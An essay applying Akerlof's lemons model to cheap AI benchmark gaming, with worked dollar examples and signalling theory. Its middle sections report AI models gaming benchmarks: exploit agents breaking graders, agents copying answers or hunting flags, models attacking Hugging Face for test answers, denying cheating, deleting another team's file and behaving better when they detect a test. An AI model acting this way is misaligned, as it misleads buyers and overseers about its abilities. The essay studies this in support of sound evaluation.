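# Will cheap benchmark gaming create a lemons market for technical claims?

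## What is a lemons market, and what would one in technical claims look like?

A lemons market is a market where good products have largely or wholly disappeared because sellers know the quality of what they offer and buyers do not. "Lemon" is American slang for a defective car, and the economist George Akerlof introduced the idea with the example of used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). He argued that buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only an average price. Owners of sound cars refuse to sell at that price, so the cars still on sale become worse on average.

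Buyers of software and AI systems are often in a similar position. A firm choosing a coding assistant sees a test score, a star rating and perhaps a published paper, while the developer has also seen the product's failures. AI has made many of these scores, ratings and papers easy to fake or inflate. If buyers respond by trusting none of them, the developers with the best products have the most to lose.

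### Akerlof's used cars

The buyer of a new car knows only the odds that it is a good one. After driving it for a year, the owner knows far more. Other buyers still can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so both sell for the same price. That price must be lower than a new car's, or every owner of a lemon would sell it and buy a new car for another chance at a good one. Owners of good used cars can't get what their cars are worth and tend to keep them, so most of the cars on offer are lemons. Akerlof proposed this as the reason a car loses so much value as soon as it leaves the showroom. Economists call it adverse selection when the mix of sellers worsens because sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not.

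With many grades of car, trade can stop entirely. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality and each buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If all the cars are on offer, their average quality is 1 and buyers will pay 1.5. Owners of cars better than 1.5 then withdraw them, the average drops to 0.75, and buyers will pay only 1.125, so more owners withdraw. At any price *p*, the cars on offer have an average quality of *p*/2, which buyers value at 3*p*/4. That is always less than the price, so no cars are sold.

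The collapse can also stop part-way. Zhang, Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance*, modelled the withdrawals round by round, with and without a minimum quality such as a regulator might impose. They found that without a minimum, buyers must be willing to pay more than twice the average quality to prevent a full collapse. With one, some of the better goods stay on sale if buyers are willing to pay anything above the average. If Akerlof's cars had a minimum quality of 0.5, the withdrawals would stop at an average quality of 1 and a price of 1.5. The best third of the cars would leave and the rest would still trade.

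### An example in dollars

*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives a version that is easier to remember, with only two levels of quality. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences published it as background to the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz. In this version, good sellers leave when a good product is worth more to them than the average product is worth to buyers.

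In a market for software tools, a good tool might be worth $100 to a buyer and cost $70 to supply, while a bad one is worth $20 and costs $10. If buyers could tell them apart, both would sell, because each is worth more than it costs. But if half the tools are good and buyers can't tell which, the average tool is worth $60 to them, so they will pay at most $60. Sellers of good tools would lose at least $10 on every sale, so they leave the market. Once buyers realize that only bad tools remain, the price falls to $20.

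How many good tools would have kept the good sellers in? If *g* is the share of tools that are good, buyers pay at most

100*g* + 20(1 − *g*) = 20 + 80*g* dollars.

Good sellers need $70, so *g* must be at least 50/80, or 62.5%. This assumes that buyers bid the price up to the average tool's full value to them. If they pay less, the share must be higher.

Once the market has settled at $20, buyers pay $20 for tools worth $20, and no seller is cheating them. The loss comes from the good tools that are no longer traded, each of which would have created $30 of value. With a hundred tools, half of them good, the possible gain from trade is $2,000, and the actual gain after the collapse is $500. Akerlof made the same point about the cost of dishonesty, which includes the legitimate business it drives out as well as the money cheated customers lose.

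In this example, the good sellers can also become unprofitable all at once. With 80 good tools and 20 bad ones, the price is $84 and the good sellers do well. The number of bad tools can rise to 48 without driving out any good seller, but the forty-ninth pushes the price below $70, and all 80 good sellers lose money. Real sellers have different costs, so they would leave more gradually, but a flood of cheap bad products can still drive out good ones whose quality hasn't changed.

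### From cars to technical claims

A technical claim is a seller's or author's statement about how well a piece of software, an AI system or a research result performs, such as the word "encrypted" on the packet of a USB memory stick. Schneier (2007) used these sticks as an example in *A Security Market for Lemons*, an early application of Akerlof's lemons model to software, because secure and insecure ones were sold with the same claims.

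A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A car crash test is the everyday case. A signal is anything buyers observe and use to infer quality, such as the sign of a restaurant chain beside a motorway. Akerlof noted that such chains cluster where few customers are local, because locals know where to eat and travellers have only the name to go on. Gaming means raising a score or rating without a matching rise in the quality it is meant to measure. A carmaker that stiffens only the parts of the body that the crash test strikes is gaming the test. (Spence's theory of signalling, for which he shared the prize, explains when a signal can keep good and bad sellers apart: roughly, when it costs the bad ones enough more to send.)

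AI companies announce new models with a selection of benchmark scores, so a single launch can contain all of these. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concludes that the benchmarks companies highlight work less as standardised measurement than as "flexible narrative devices" for positioning a product. Many of these benchmarks are presented as measures of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics, so a claim based on an accurate score can still be too broad.

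Not everyone accepts that software resembles used cars. Financial Cryptography's *We pluck the lemons; you get the plums* (2007), a blog post prompted by Schneier's essay, held that security is not about lemons and that citing Akerlof leads readers "down the garden path". A mailing-list message by Leichter (2007), *interesting paper on the economics of security*, quotes another contributor's more specific objection that each used car is unique, so nobody can know in advance how well it will run. Copies of a program are identical, so a careful test of one could in principle inform every buyer.

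This objection has real force, because people can learn how well software works by testing it, but few do. In *Why is it so hard to buy things that work well?*, Luu describes the engineer Kyle Kingsbury, who spent years publishing tests of database products while vendors disputed the results and attacked his character, until companies in the field began to take correctness seriously. Luu observes that most industries never get someone like Kingsbury. For an AI system, one test may also not be enough for every user, since a tool that does well on one firm's code can do badly on another's, sometimes in ways that show only after months of use.

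Akerlof's argument also requires sellers to know the quality of what they sell, and technical claims may not meet this second requirement. A developer who sincerely believes an inflated score has no reason to withdraw a good product or push a bad one. Buyer and seller are then making the same mistake, which is harmful but is not adverse selection.

### Three outcomes under one name

Writers on technology use "market for lemons" to mean at least three things: a signal becomes less informative, good sellers leave the market, or sellers stay but cut quality because buyers do not reward it. Each can happen without the others, and only the exit of good sellers is a lemons market in Akerlof's sense.

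When a test stops distinguishing good tools from bad ones, sellers of good tools lose money but don't necessarily leave the market. Suppose only good tools used to pass a test, but it becomes so easy to game that every tool passes. Buyers who paid $100 for a tool that passed and $20 for one that failed now pay the same price for every tool. If half the tools are good, that price is $60, which is too low for the good sellers, so they leave. If 80% are good, the price is $84, and the good sellers stay but earn $16 less per sale.

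Most of the recent writing on software documents only this loss. Williams (2026), in *The Software Supply Chain as a Market for Lemons*, reviewed 252 web sources and 870 Reddit threads on how programmers choose open-source packages, the free components they use to build most software. Programmers rely on stars, download counts and contributor activity. Williams finds that these signals have been undermined by deliberate manipulation and by unintentional inflation from ordinary use of AI tools. Of the web sources, 54.6% offered advice without reporting that anyone had acted on it, and much of the advice was to replace one easily produced signal with another. Williams concludes that the situation points towards a market for lemons, because faking a signal is now easier than earning it. The review is good evidence that the signals have become less reliable, but it doesn't show that the maintainers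 of good packages are leaving, and because the packages are free, a falling price can't push them out.

Luu calls nearly every consumer and business market a market for lemons, but writes mainly about sellers cutting quality. Luu argues that a vendor that falsely says its product works does roughly as well as one whose product does work, and spends much less. Luu's examples include a leading data-synchronisation service whose website stresses reliability but whose design loses and corrupts data. Luu also cites cars, where perhaps one manufacturer, Volvo, seriously tried to build in more structural safety than the standard crash tests can show, and it did poorly as an independent business. In the dollar example, the good seller cuts quality by switching to the $10 tool when the price is $60, and keeps $50. Akerlof's opening page mentions an incentive to sell poor goods, but the cars in his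 model have a fixed quality, and their owners decide only whether to sell.

Detecting quality cuts takes different evidence from detecting exit. A list of who is still selling shows which sellers have left, but finding quality cuts requires measuring the same seller's product repeatedly. Schneier describes both problems in his essay. He writes that without a strong signal of quality, security vendors have little reason to invest in good products, and those that do invest "tend to die a quiet and lonely death".

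In *Selling Lemons*, the designer Frank Chimero applies the idea even more broadly, to online shopping, dating, search results, social media and hiring. He says the internet as a whole has reached its "lemon stage", where sellers survive more by gaming the system than by improving the product, and the people who created the value drift away. He thinks the extension to AI-generated content is obvious enough to leave to the reader. The essay draws on experience, such as shopping online for a sleep mask, and has no data on prices or departures. It does correctly describe one feature of Akerlof's model, which is that good products can disappear even when buyers and sellers all act sensibly and without malice.

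The most careful application to AI tests the buyers' half of the argument. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make thirty decisions each about whether a skin lesion looked malignant, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could rely on themselves or on one of ten simulated AI systems. Three, six or nine of the ten were lemons, which were right 15% of the time, while the good systems were right 90% of the time. Some participants also saw an accuracy label on every good system and a third of the lemons.

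The label did not change how often people used AI, but it did steer them away from lemons. Out of a possible 300 coins per task, it raised average earnings by about 36 coins with three lemons in the pool and 24 with six. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, partly because only one of the four labelled systems was good, compared with four of six when the pool held six lemons. A label that some bad products also carry can therefore be well worth having until bad products make up too much of the pool. Erlei and colleagues kept prices fixed and had no sellers making choices, so the experiment could not show whether sellers would leave the market.

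### Four signs, and a rival explanation

If cheap gaming were creating a lemons market, we should see four changes, illustrated here with figures from the dollar example. The premium for a high score should shrink, from $80 more than a fail when buyers trust a pass to nothing extra when a pass is worthless. Good sellers should leave the market or stop reporting scores that buyers no longer believe. Trade should shrink, from a hundred tools to fifty if half were good. The average quality of the tools on sale should fall, from $60 of value per tool to $20. Akerlof's paper directly predicts the last two changes.

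None of these is conclusive alone. A shrinking premium shows only that the signal has lost information. Low trade can have causes other than hidden quality. When Erlei and colleagues let one group see exactly which systems were good, participants in that group still handed over only 58% of their decisions. The exit of good sellers is the most telling sign, provided that they leave because of the price.

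Congestion can look much like a lemons market. In a congested market, buyers could recognise a good product if they looked at it, but there are too many products to look through. The Wall Street Journal's *Vibe-Coded AI 'Slop' Is Flooding the World With Potentially Dangerous Code* (2026) reports that GitHub, the main repository of open-source code, has introduced new policies and features to deal with a flood of carelessly made AI-written software. Page (2026), in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, distinguishes the two problems. Quality that buyers cannot see can make a market partly unravel, whereas the difficulty of searching and the amount of information weaken competition in a different way. Page expects AI to help consumers with both problems.

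Suppose that checking a tool costs a buyer $2 and always reveals whether it is good. If half the tools are good, a buyer needs two checks on average to find a good one, at a cost of $4. If only one in twenty is good, the buyer needs twenty checks on average, at a cost of $40. A buyer who values a good tool at $100 can gain at most $30 from one that costs $70 to supply, so searching is no longer worthwhile. Sellers of good tools then lose their customers and may well close, even though any buyer who checked their tools would have seen that they were good.

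| Sign | Lemons market | Quality cutting | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium for a high score | Shrinks | Already small | Holds for products that buyers check |
| Good sellers | Exit or stop reporting | Stay, with worse products | Exit if buyers never find them |
| Trade | Shrinks | May hold up | Falls per product; the total may grow |
| Average quality | Falls as the best leave | Falls within each seller's range | Falls among products listed, less among those bought |

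One way to tell congestion from a lemons market is to see what a buyer offers for a single good tool after having time to examine it. Under congestion, the buyer recognizes that the tool is good and will pay up to $100. In a lemons market, the buyer still can't tell whether it is good and offers $60 or less. A better search engine would solve congestion but wouldn't help buyers judge quality in a lemons market.

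## How cheap has it become to game a benchmark?

AI agents have made it much easier to find and exploit flaws in a benchmark's harness, the software that runs a system on the benchmark and computes its score. This used to take a skilled engineer with time to read the code. In May 2026 researchers reported that a coding agent had done it for ten benchmarks, and had reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Some other ways of gaming a benchmark were easy long before agents existed, and agents have barely changed how much effort they take.

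Sellers who game benchmarks do not publish what they spend, so figures in dollars or hours are scarce, and most of the comparison has to be in labour and computing. A full estimate also has to include the expected penalty for getting caught, which does not necessarily fall when the work gets easier.

### Three older methods

A developer can raise a score by training a model on the benchmark's own questions and answers. The presence of such material in training data is called contamination, and it can happen by accident because developers train on text from the web, where many benchmarks are published. NetArena, a test of managing computer networks, has 5,000 questions and their answers in its public code repository. Training on a benchmark takes almost no extra labour, since the developer is paying for the training anyway, and this was true before agents too. There is no good estimate of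 how much money it costs.

Contamination can now also happen through agents, without anyone deciding on it. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark for machine-learning engineering agents, in which the agent trains a model and is judged by a single test score. They track whether the agent cheats by altering the code that computes the score or by reading the test data during training.

Contamination may account for much of a very high score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in a web browser component and tests whether it can turn them into working attacks. OpenAI warned that earlier exposure to those flaws may have inflated the result, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The model scored 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical flaws, according to *GPT-6 Astra*,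 a review of the launch by the consultancy noze. The rebuilt benchmark may be harder, so memory may not explain all of the 61-point drop.

Sellers can also report the best score from many runs or many variants of a system. AI labs have done this with private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Suppose a system has an even chance of passing each of 23 tasks. Its average score is 50%, but the best of ten runs averages about 66%. With 500 tasks, scores vary less between runs, and the best of ten averages only about 53.5%. Real systems gain less because they pass or fail some tasks nearly every time.

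*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) ran AI agents on 23 security tasks, and each attempt used about 3.7 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. Ten runs through all 23 tasks would use about 850 million tokens, so at an illustrative $1 per million, the 16 lucky points would cost about $850. A multiple-choice question on an older benchmark might take a few hundred tokens, so this kind of gaming has become more expensive per run. The only saving from using agents is the labour of making the variants.

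The third method is to choose favourable settings, such as more time, better tools or extra attempts. ExploitBench combines what a model achieves in five attempts at each flaw. A system that succeeds 30% of the time on one attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The setup can matter as much as the number of attempts. OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, while noze gives the test operators' figure as 63%. A higher score from a special setup is misleading unless customers get the same setup. Trying out settings takes a few extra runs, as it always has.

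### Breaking the harness

Exploiting a benchmark's harness used to require human work. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* (ddkang) describes an early checklist for finding such flaws. It gives the example of SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark that stored its test files where an agent could overwrite them and pass every test. Someone has to work through such a checklist for each benchmark, and again whenever the benchmark changes.

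In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, used an exploit agent to score highly on eight AI benchmarks without solving any of the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on five benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer. Wang blamed the way people build benchmarks, which he said skips design stages that older software projects explicitly included.

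The full study, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed in May. It presents BenchJack, a program that directs an ordinary coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent maps how the benchmark works and where the tested system's output reaches the grader, then searches for flaws. Finally, it writes an exploit and keeps improving it until it passes as many tasks as possible. The exploit had to start the benchmark in the official way and could use only information and actions available to a system taking the test. If a seller submitted it, the harness would therefore treat it as a normal entry.

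BenchJack checks benchmarks for eight classes of flaw, which Wang and colleagues drew from past cases of cheating. Most have an equivalent in a badly run school exam.

| Flaw in the benchmark | Equivalent in an exam |
|---|---|
| The tested system and the grader share an environment | The pupil sits the exam in the examiner's office |
| The answers are within reach | The answer key is in the desk |
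| The grader runs code that the tested system supplies | The examiner carries out any order written on the paper |
| An AI judge follows instructions in the answer | The essay asks for full marks and the marker obliges |
| The grader matches text too loosely | A pupil who writes down every possible answer is right |
| The scoring logic has gaps | A paper that the examiner cannot mark does not count as a fail |
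| The grader trusts results that the tested system could have altered | The pupil reports the mark |
| The tested system has permissions it does not need | The pupil has the keys to the building |

The ten benchmarks contain more than 8,600 tasks in coding, web browsing, desktop computing and similar work. BenchJack found 219 flaws in them and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. On nine, the exploit passed nearly all the tasks. Only AgentBench, a collection of quite different tests, stayed below 90%. Most of the flaws affect either one task or the whole benchmark, and the benchmark-wide flaws produce the very high scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI retired earlier in 2026, nine lines of code made the harness report every test as passed.

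The standard audit takes about six requests to a coding agent, though each can start a long stretch of work. Wang and colleagues also offer it as a single command for people who already use a coding agent, and they describe the human supervision as minimal. Figures for the dollar cost and for the engineer's time that the agent replaces are harder to find.

Cheap exploits matter most for small sellers, because a large company could always afford an engineer to do the work. Small sellers are also the ones buyers know least about. In the dollar example, a false pass that buyers trust brings a bad seller $80 more per sale, and the seller pays for the exploit once but uses the score on every sale. If an engineer's time came to $16,000, the exploit would pay for itself after 200 sales, but if an agent did the work for $80, one sale would cover it. Both prices are invented, and neither includes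 a penalty.

### Repairs are cheap too

Coding agents can also repair a harness. Wang and colleagues gave each exploit to a second agent to fix, and the fixes nearly always blocked the original exploit. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks again, only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Others, including those for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench (which tests command-line work), left the benchmark highly exploitable.

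The four benchmarks that held up were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Wang and colleagues attribute this to good initial design, such as keeping the tested system well separated from the grader. Over up to three rounds of attack and repair, they cut the share of exploitable tasks in these four from near 100% to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. In the benchmarks that stayed exploitable, the tested system and the grader often ran in the same place, which Wang and colleagues call one of the "design choices to be undone" rather than a bug that a patch can fix.

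Zero here means that BenchJack found no further exploit, though a stronger agent might. The repairs also don't address contamination or picking the best of many runs. Still, this is good news for buyers, because a benchmark's designers can run the same attack before release at no greater cost than a dishonest seller. A buyer looking at an old score needs to know whether the seller obtained it before or after the repair.

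### What models do without being asked

BenchJack measured how much an agent could game benchmarks when told to look for flaws. For ordinary benchmark runs, the best evidence of gaming comes from reading transcripts of what models did.

The developer of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, claimed that it scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can write fixes for real software projects. According to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the projects' stored history. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%. The model might have solved some of those tasks without copying, so its real ability lies somewhere between the two figures.

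Kouremetis and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models from seven companies for cheating on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a benchmark in which an agent breaks into a computer system to find a hidden string called a flag. Each model attempted every task three times, once with no instruction about cheating, once with an instruction to solve the task legitimately, and once with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. An AI judge read all 1,518 transcripts, a pattern-matching program searched them for signs of cheating the judge had missed, and people settled the remaining disagreements. They analysed 1,495 transcripts after excluding one model's faulty runs under the second instruction.

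With no instruction about cheating, the 22 models passed tasks 210 times, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. They cheated by searching the web for published solutions or looking for the flag in the testing software. All but one model cheated at least once. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of the 23 tasks, so a buyer comparing scores would have seen a three-way tie. Without the cheated passes, their totals were 8, 11 and 15 respectively.

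These figures probably overstate how much the models' abilities fell short of their scores. The agents had web tools, and the instructions in the first condition didn't forbid looking up the answers. When the instructions did forbid it, many models could solve the tasks honestly. Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20 with the milder instruction. Across all 22 models, clean passes rose from 132 with no instruction to 174 with the strictest one. This suggests that the original total of 210 passes was about a fifth too high, rather than the nearly three-fifths implied by simply removing the cheated passes. Even with the strictest instruction, eight models still produced cheated passes.

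Earlier estimates for the same benchmark were far lower. Kouremetis and colleagues report that NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in about 0.3% of its logs, and that another study, called Meerkat, found it in 3.4% of successful runs. They explain the difference partly by their wider definition of cheating and partly by their first condition, since other evaluators may have discouraged cheating by default. They also counted failed attempts, but that can't explain why their rate is higher than Meerkat's, because their 37.1% and Meerkat's 3.4% are both shares of successful runs. I would not treat any of the three figures as the rate at which AI models cheat, because that rate depends heavily on the instructions and on whether the models can find the answers by searching the web.

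### What the seller knows

A model may cheat on a benchmark without its developer knowing or intending it. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, and NIST notes that this can lead a model to unintended solutions that earn the reward, a problem known as reward hacking.

In an extreme case in July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find the answers to tests they were taking. OpenAI was clearly not trying to raise its own score. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that the models had been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for over two months before a crash alerted the company.

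A developer in this position is making the same mistake as the buyer, so this is not adverse selection. But the developer can easily discover the mistake by reading the transcripts, which the buyer usually doesn't have. Asking the model whether it cheated is no substitute for reading them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

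Reading transcripts takes effort, and a developer who does it may be worse off. In the Dreadnode study, the average transcript ran to about 111 messages, and the AI judge tended to miss cheating in transcripts longer than 100. A developer who audits carefully and removes the cheated passes has to publish a lower score. For the average model in that study, with no instruction about cheating, this would have meant reporting 26.1% instead of 41.5%, alongside competitors who had not checked. A developer who checks and publishes the higher score anyway knows something the buyer does not, which is the problem Akerlof described.

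### Do newer models cheat less?

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan. The tests cover 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish a job. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using.

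Gray Swan tested 20 models. The rates below for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
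| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. This compares companies at one moment, on tasks meant to resemble ordinary work, so it can't by itself show that cheating on benchmarks is falling. There is some evidence of improvement over time. Rogero reports that in June 2026 the testing organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same harness. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks.

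Some of the improvement may last only while a model recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. If they hold up, published cheating rates could understate how often models will cheat when customers use them for work.

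Agents may also behave worse in teams than alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A developer that uses many agents to improve a product's score could therefore end up with a gamed result that no person asked for.

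If models cheated less spontaneously, accidental false scores would be rarer, but deliberate gaming would not necessarily cost a seller more. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found BenchJack's exploits after being instructed to look for them. Deliberate gaming would become more expensive only if models refused such instructions or benchmark designers left fewer flaws to find.

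## What does theory predict when a quality signal becomes nearly free to fake?

Good sellers can leave a market while faking a quality signal still costs quite a lot. In the dollar example, where a good tool is worth $100 and a bad one $20, they leave once a bad seller can get a false pass for less than $50 a sale. That threshold depends on several assumptions, and under some fairly ordinary conditions good sellers stay even when faking is free.

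### Spence's condition

Employers could sensibly pay more for educated workers even if education taught nothing useful. Spence (1973) showed how in *Job Market Signaling*, using a model with two groups of workers whom an employer can't tell apart. Weaker workers produce 1 and able ones produce 2. Getting *y* units of education costs a weaker worker *y* in money and effort, but an able worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

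Qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1, so a weaker worker won't qualify if *y*\* is more than 1, while an able worker will as long as *y*\*/2 is less than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. Economists call this separating, because the two groups send different signals. When both groups send the same signal, it is called pooling. Spence's condition for separation is that the signal costs the weaker group enough more that only able workers find it worth sending.

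If education cost both groups the same, the employer could learn nothing from it, yet workers might have to keep getting it. Suppose half the workers are weak, and the employer pays the average productivity of 1.5 to those who qualify and 1 to anyone who doesn't. Everyone will qualify if doing so costs less than 0.5. The employer then never meets an unqualified worker and has no reason to revise the rule. Similarly, sellers could have to keep reporting scores on a benchmark that every tool passes, because buyers might still assume the worst about a tool with no score.

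Even when a signal costs weaker workers more than able ones, it may not separate them. If education came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit wouldn't deter the weaker workers, and three would cost the able ones more than they gained. A market with one trivial benchmark and one extremely demanding one would have the same problem.

### The $50 threshold

Suppose half the tools on sale are good, and every good tool passes a benchmark at no extra cost. A share *b* of the bad tools also pass, which is the false-pass rate. Of the tools that pass, the share that are good is

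0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*b*) = 1 / (1 + *b*).

Buyers pay $20 for a tool that fails, and for one that passes they pay

20 + 80 / (1 + *b*) dollars.

If no bad tools pass the benchmark, the price is $100. It falls to $70, the cost of supplying a good tool, when *b* reaches 0.6. Good sellers can therefore cover their costs as long as no more than 60% of bad tools pass.

The number of bad sellers who try gaming the benchmark depends on *c*, their cost per sale of faking a pass, including the expected penalty for being caught. Gaming is profitable if a passing tool sells for more than 20 + *c*. As more bad sellers game, that price falls until gaming is no longer profitable for the rest.

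| Gaming cost per sale | Bad sellers who game | Price of a passing tool | Good seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 or more | None | $100 | $30 |
| $70 | 14% | $90 | $20 |
| $60 | 33% | $80 | $10 |
| $50 | 60% | $70 | $0 |
| Under $50 | All, until good sellers leave | $60, then $20 | None; they leave |

Between $50 and $80, each dollar drop in the gaming cost reduces the good sellers' profit by a dollar. Below $50, gaming is profitable at any price high enough to keep good sellers in business, so all the bad sellers game and the market collapses as it would with no benchmark. After that, passing the benchmark earns a seller nothing extra, so nobody pays to fake a pass. A market with very little gaming might therefore be healthy or already collapsed.

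Spending on gaming can offset the value created by good tools even before the market fails. With a hundred tools on sale and a gaming cost of exactly $50, all fifty good tools still trade and create $1,500 of value, but thirty bad sellers have spent $50 each on gaming, also $1,500 in total. If that money paid for real work rather than fines, the market's net gain is $500, no more than it would be after the good sellers had left.

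The $50 threshold is the difference between the cost of supplying a good tool ($70) and the value of a bad one ($20). It doesn't depend on the share of bad tools, as long as good ones make up less than the 62.5% that would sustain the market without a signal. But the larger the share of bad tools, the lower the false-pass rate must be for the market to survive. If only one tool in five is good, the rate has to stay below 15% rather than 60%.

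The cost of gaming is spread over a seller's sales, so the cost per sale falls as the seller gains customers. At the engineer's invented price of $16,000, it drops below $50 only after 320 sales, so this market would be safe only from small bad sellers. At the agent's $80, it drops below $50 after two sales, and only a penalty could then keep it above that level. A one-in-ten chance of losing $500 on each sale would be just enough, because it adds an expected cost of $50 per sale.

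### Relaxing the assumptions

All this assumes that buyers can't test a tool before paying and must judge it by its benchmark score alone. It also assumes that good tools cost much more to supply than bad ones, and that only bad sellers inflate their scores.

The market can survive free gaming of the benchmark if sellers have another signal. To work on its own, that signal must cost a bad seller at least $80 a sale, which is everything a trusted pass would bring in, and a good seller at most $30, which is the good seller's whole margin. A signal that costs bad sellers only twice as much as good sellers, like Spence's education, would not meet both conditions. The two signals can also work together. If gaming the benchmark costs $40, which is too little to save the market, a second signal that costs bad sellers another $40 and good sellers $20 would bring a bad seller's total to $80. No bad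 seller would then game, and good sellers would keep $10 a sale.

Letting buyers test the tools makes an even bigger difference, and the tests don't have to be very good. Suppose gaming is free and every bad tool passes the benchmark, but buyers can run a cheap trial that never rejects a good tool and catches 40% of the bad ones. The other 60% of bad tools pass both checks, which is the highest false-pass rate at which good sellers stay in the market. A trial that catches more bad tools leaves good sellers a profit. If the same trick fooled both the benchmark and the trial, the trial would add nothing.

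The assumption about costs may be the least realistic one for software. Most of the cost of a good program is development, and another copy costs almost nothing. If $60 of the $70 is development cost spread over expected sales, a seller who has already paid it will keep selling at any price above $10. Cheap gaming then wouldn't drive out existing products, but it would do damage later, when developers decided that the next good tool wasn't worth building. If a good tool cost no more than a bad one to develop and copy, developers would still build good tools, because either kind would be profitable at $20.

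The bad tools in the example are worth more than they cost, so they sell even when buyers know they are bad. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras, 2025) shows that when bad goods cost more than they are worth, hiding some information can increase trade. In one of its illustrations, a quarter of the sellers have a good worth 1 that costs 1/2 to supply, and the rest have a worthless good that costs 1/8. If buyers can identify every good, only a quarter of the sellers trade. If a public signal groups each good seller with one bad one, buyers will pay the average value of 1/2, which just covers the good seller's cost, and half the sellers trade. A marketplace that earns a commission on each sale may therefore have little objection to buyers learning less.

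### When everyone inflates

If every seller can add ten points to a score, buyers who know this can subtract ten and be no worse off. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't work when some sellers can add more than others. For example, a tool that would score 80 without gaming and gains 5 will rank below one that would score 60 and gains 30.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models senders of a signal who differ in their natural action, which here is the score a seller would get without trying to impress anyone, and in their gaming ability. When gaming becomes easier or the rewards grow, scores become more informative about sellers' gaming ability and less informative about what they would have scored naturally. Adding an audience can have the same effect, so a benchmark that served a few specialists well may become less useful to them once every large customer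 looks at it.

The loss of information is gradual in this model, unlike the sudden exit at $50. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write the reported score as

score = quality + *m* × *β* × *γ*,

where *γ* is the seller's gaming ability, *m* is how easy the score is to manipulate, and *β* is how much credit buyers give for each extra point. Suppose gaming ability varies as much as quality does and has no connection with it. After sellers have responded, one extra point on the score is worth, on average,

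1 / (1 + *m*²*β*²)

points of real quality.

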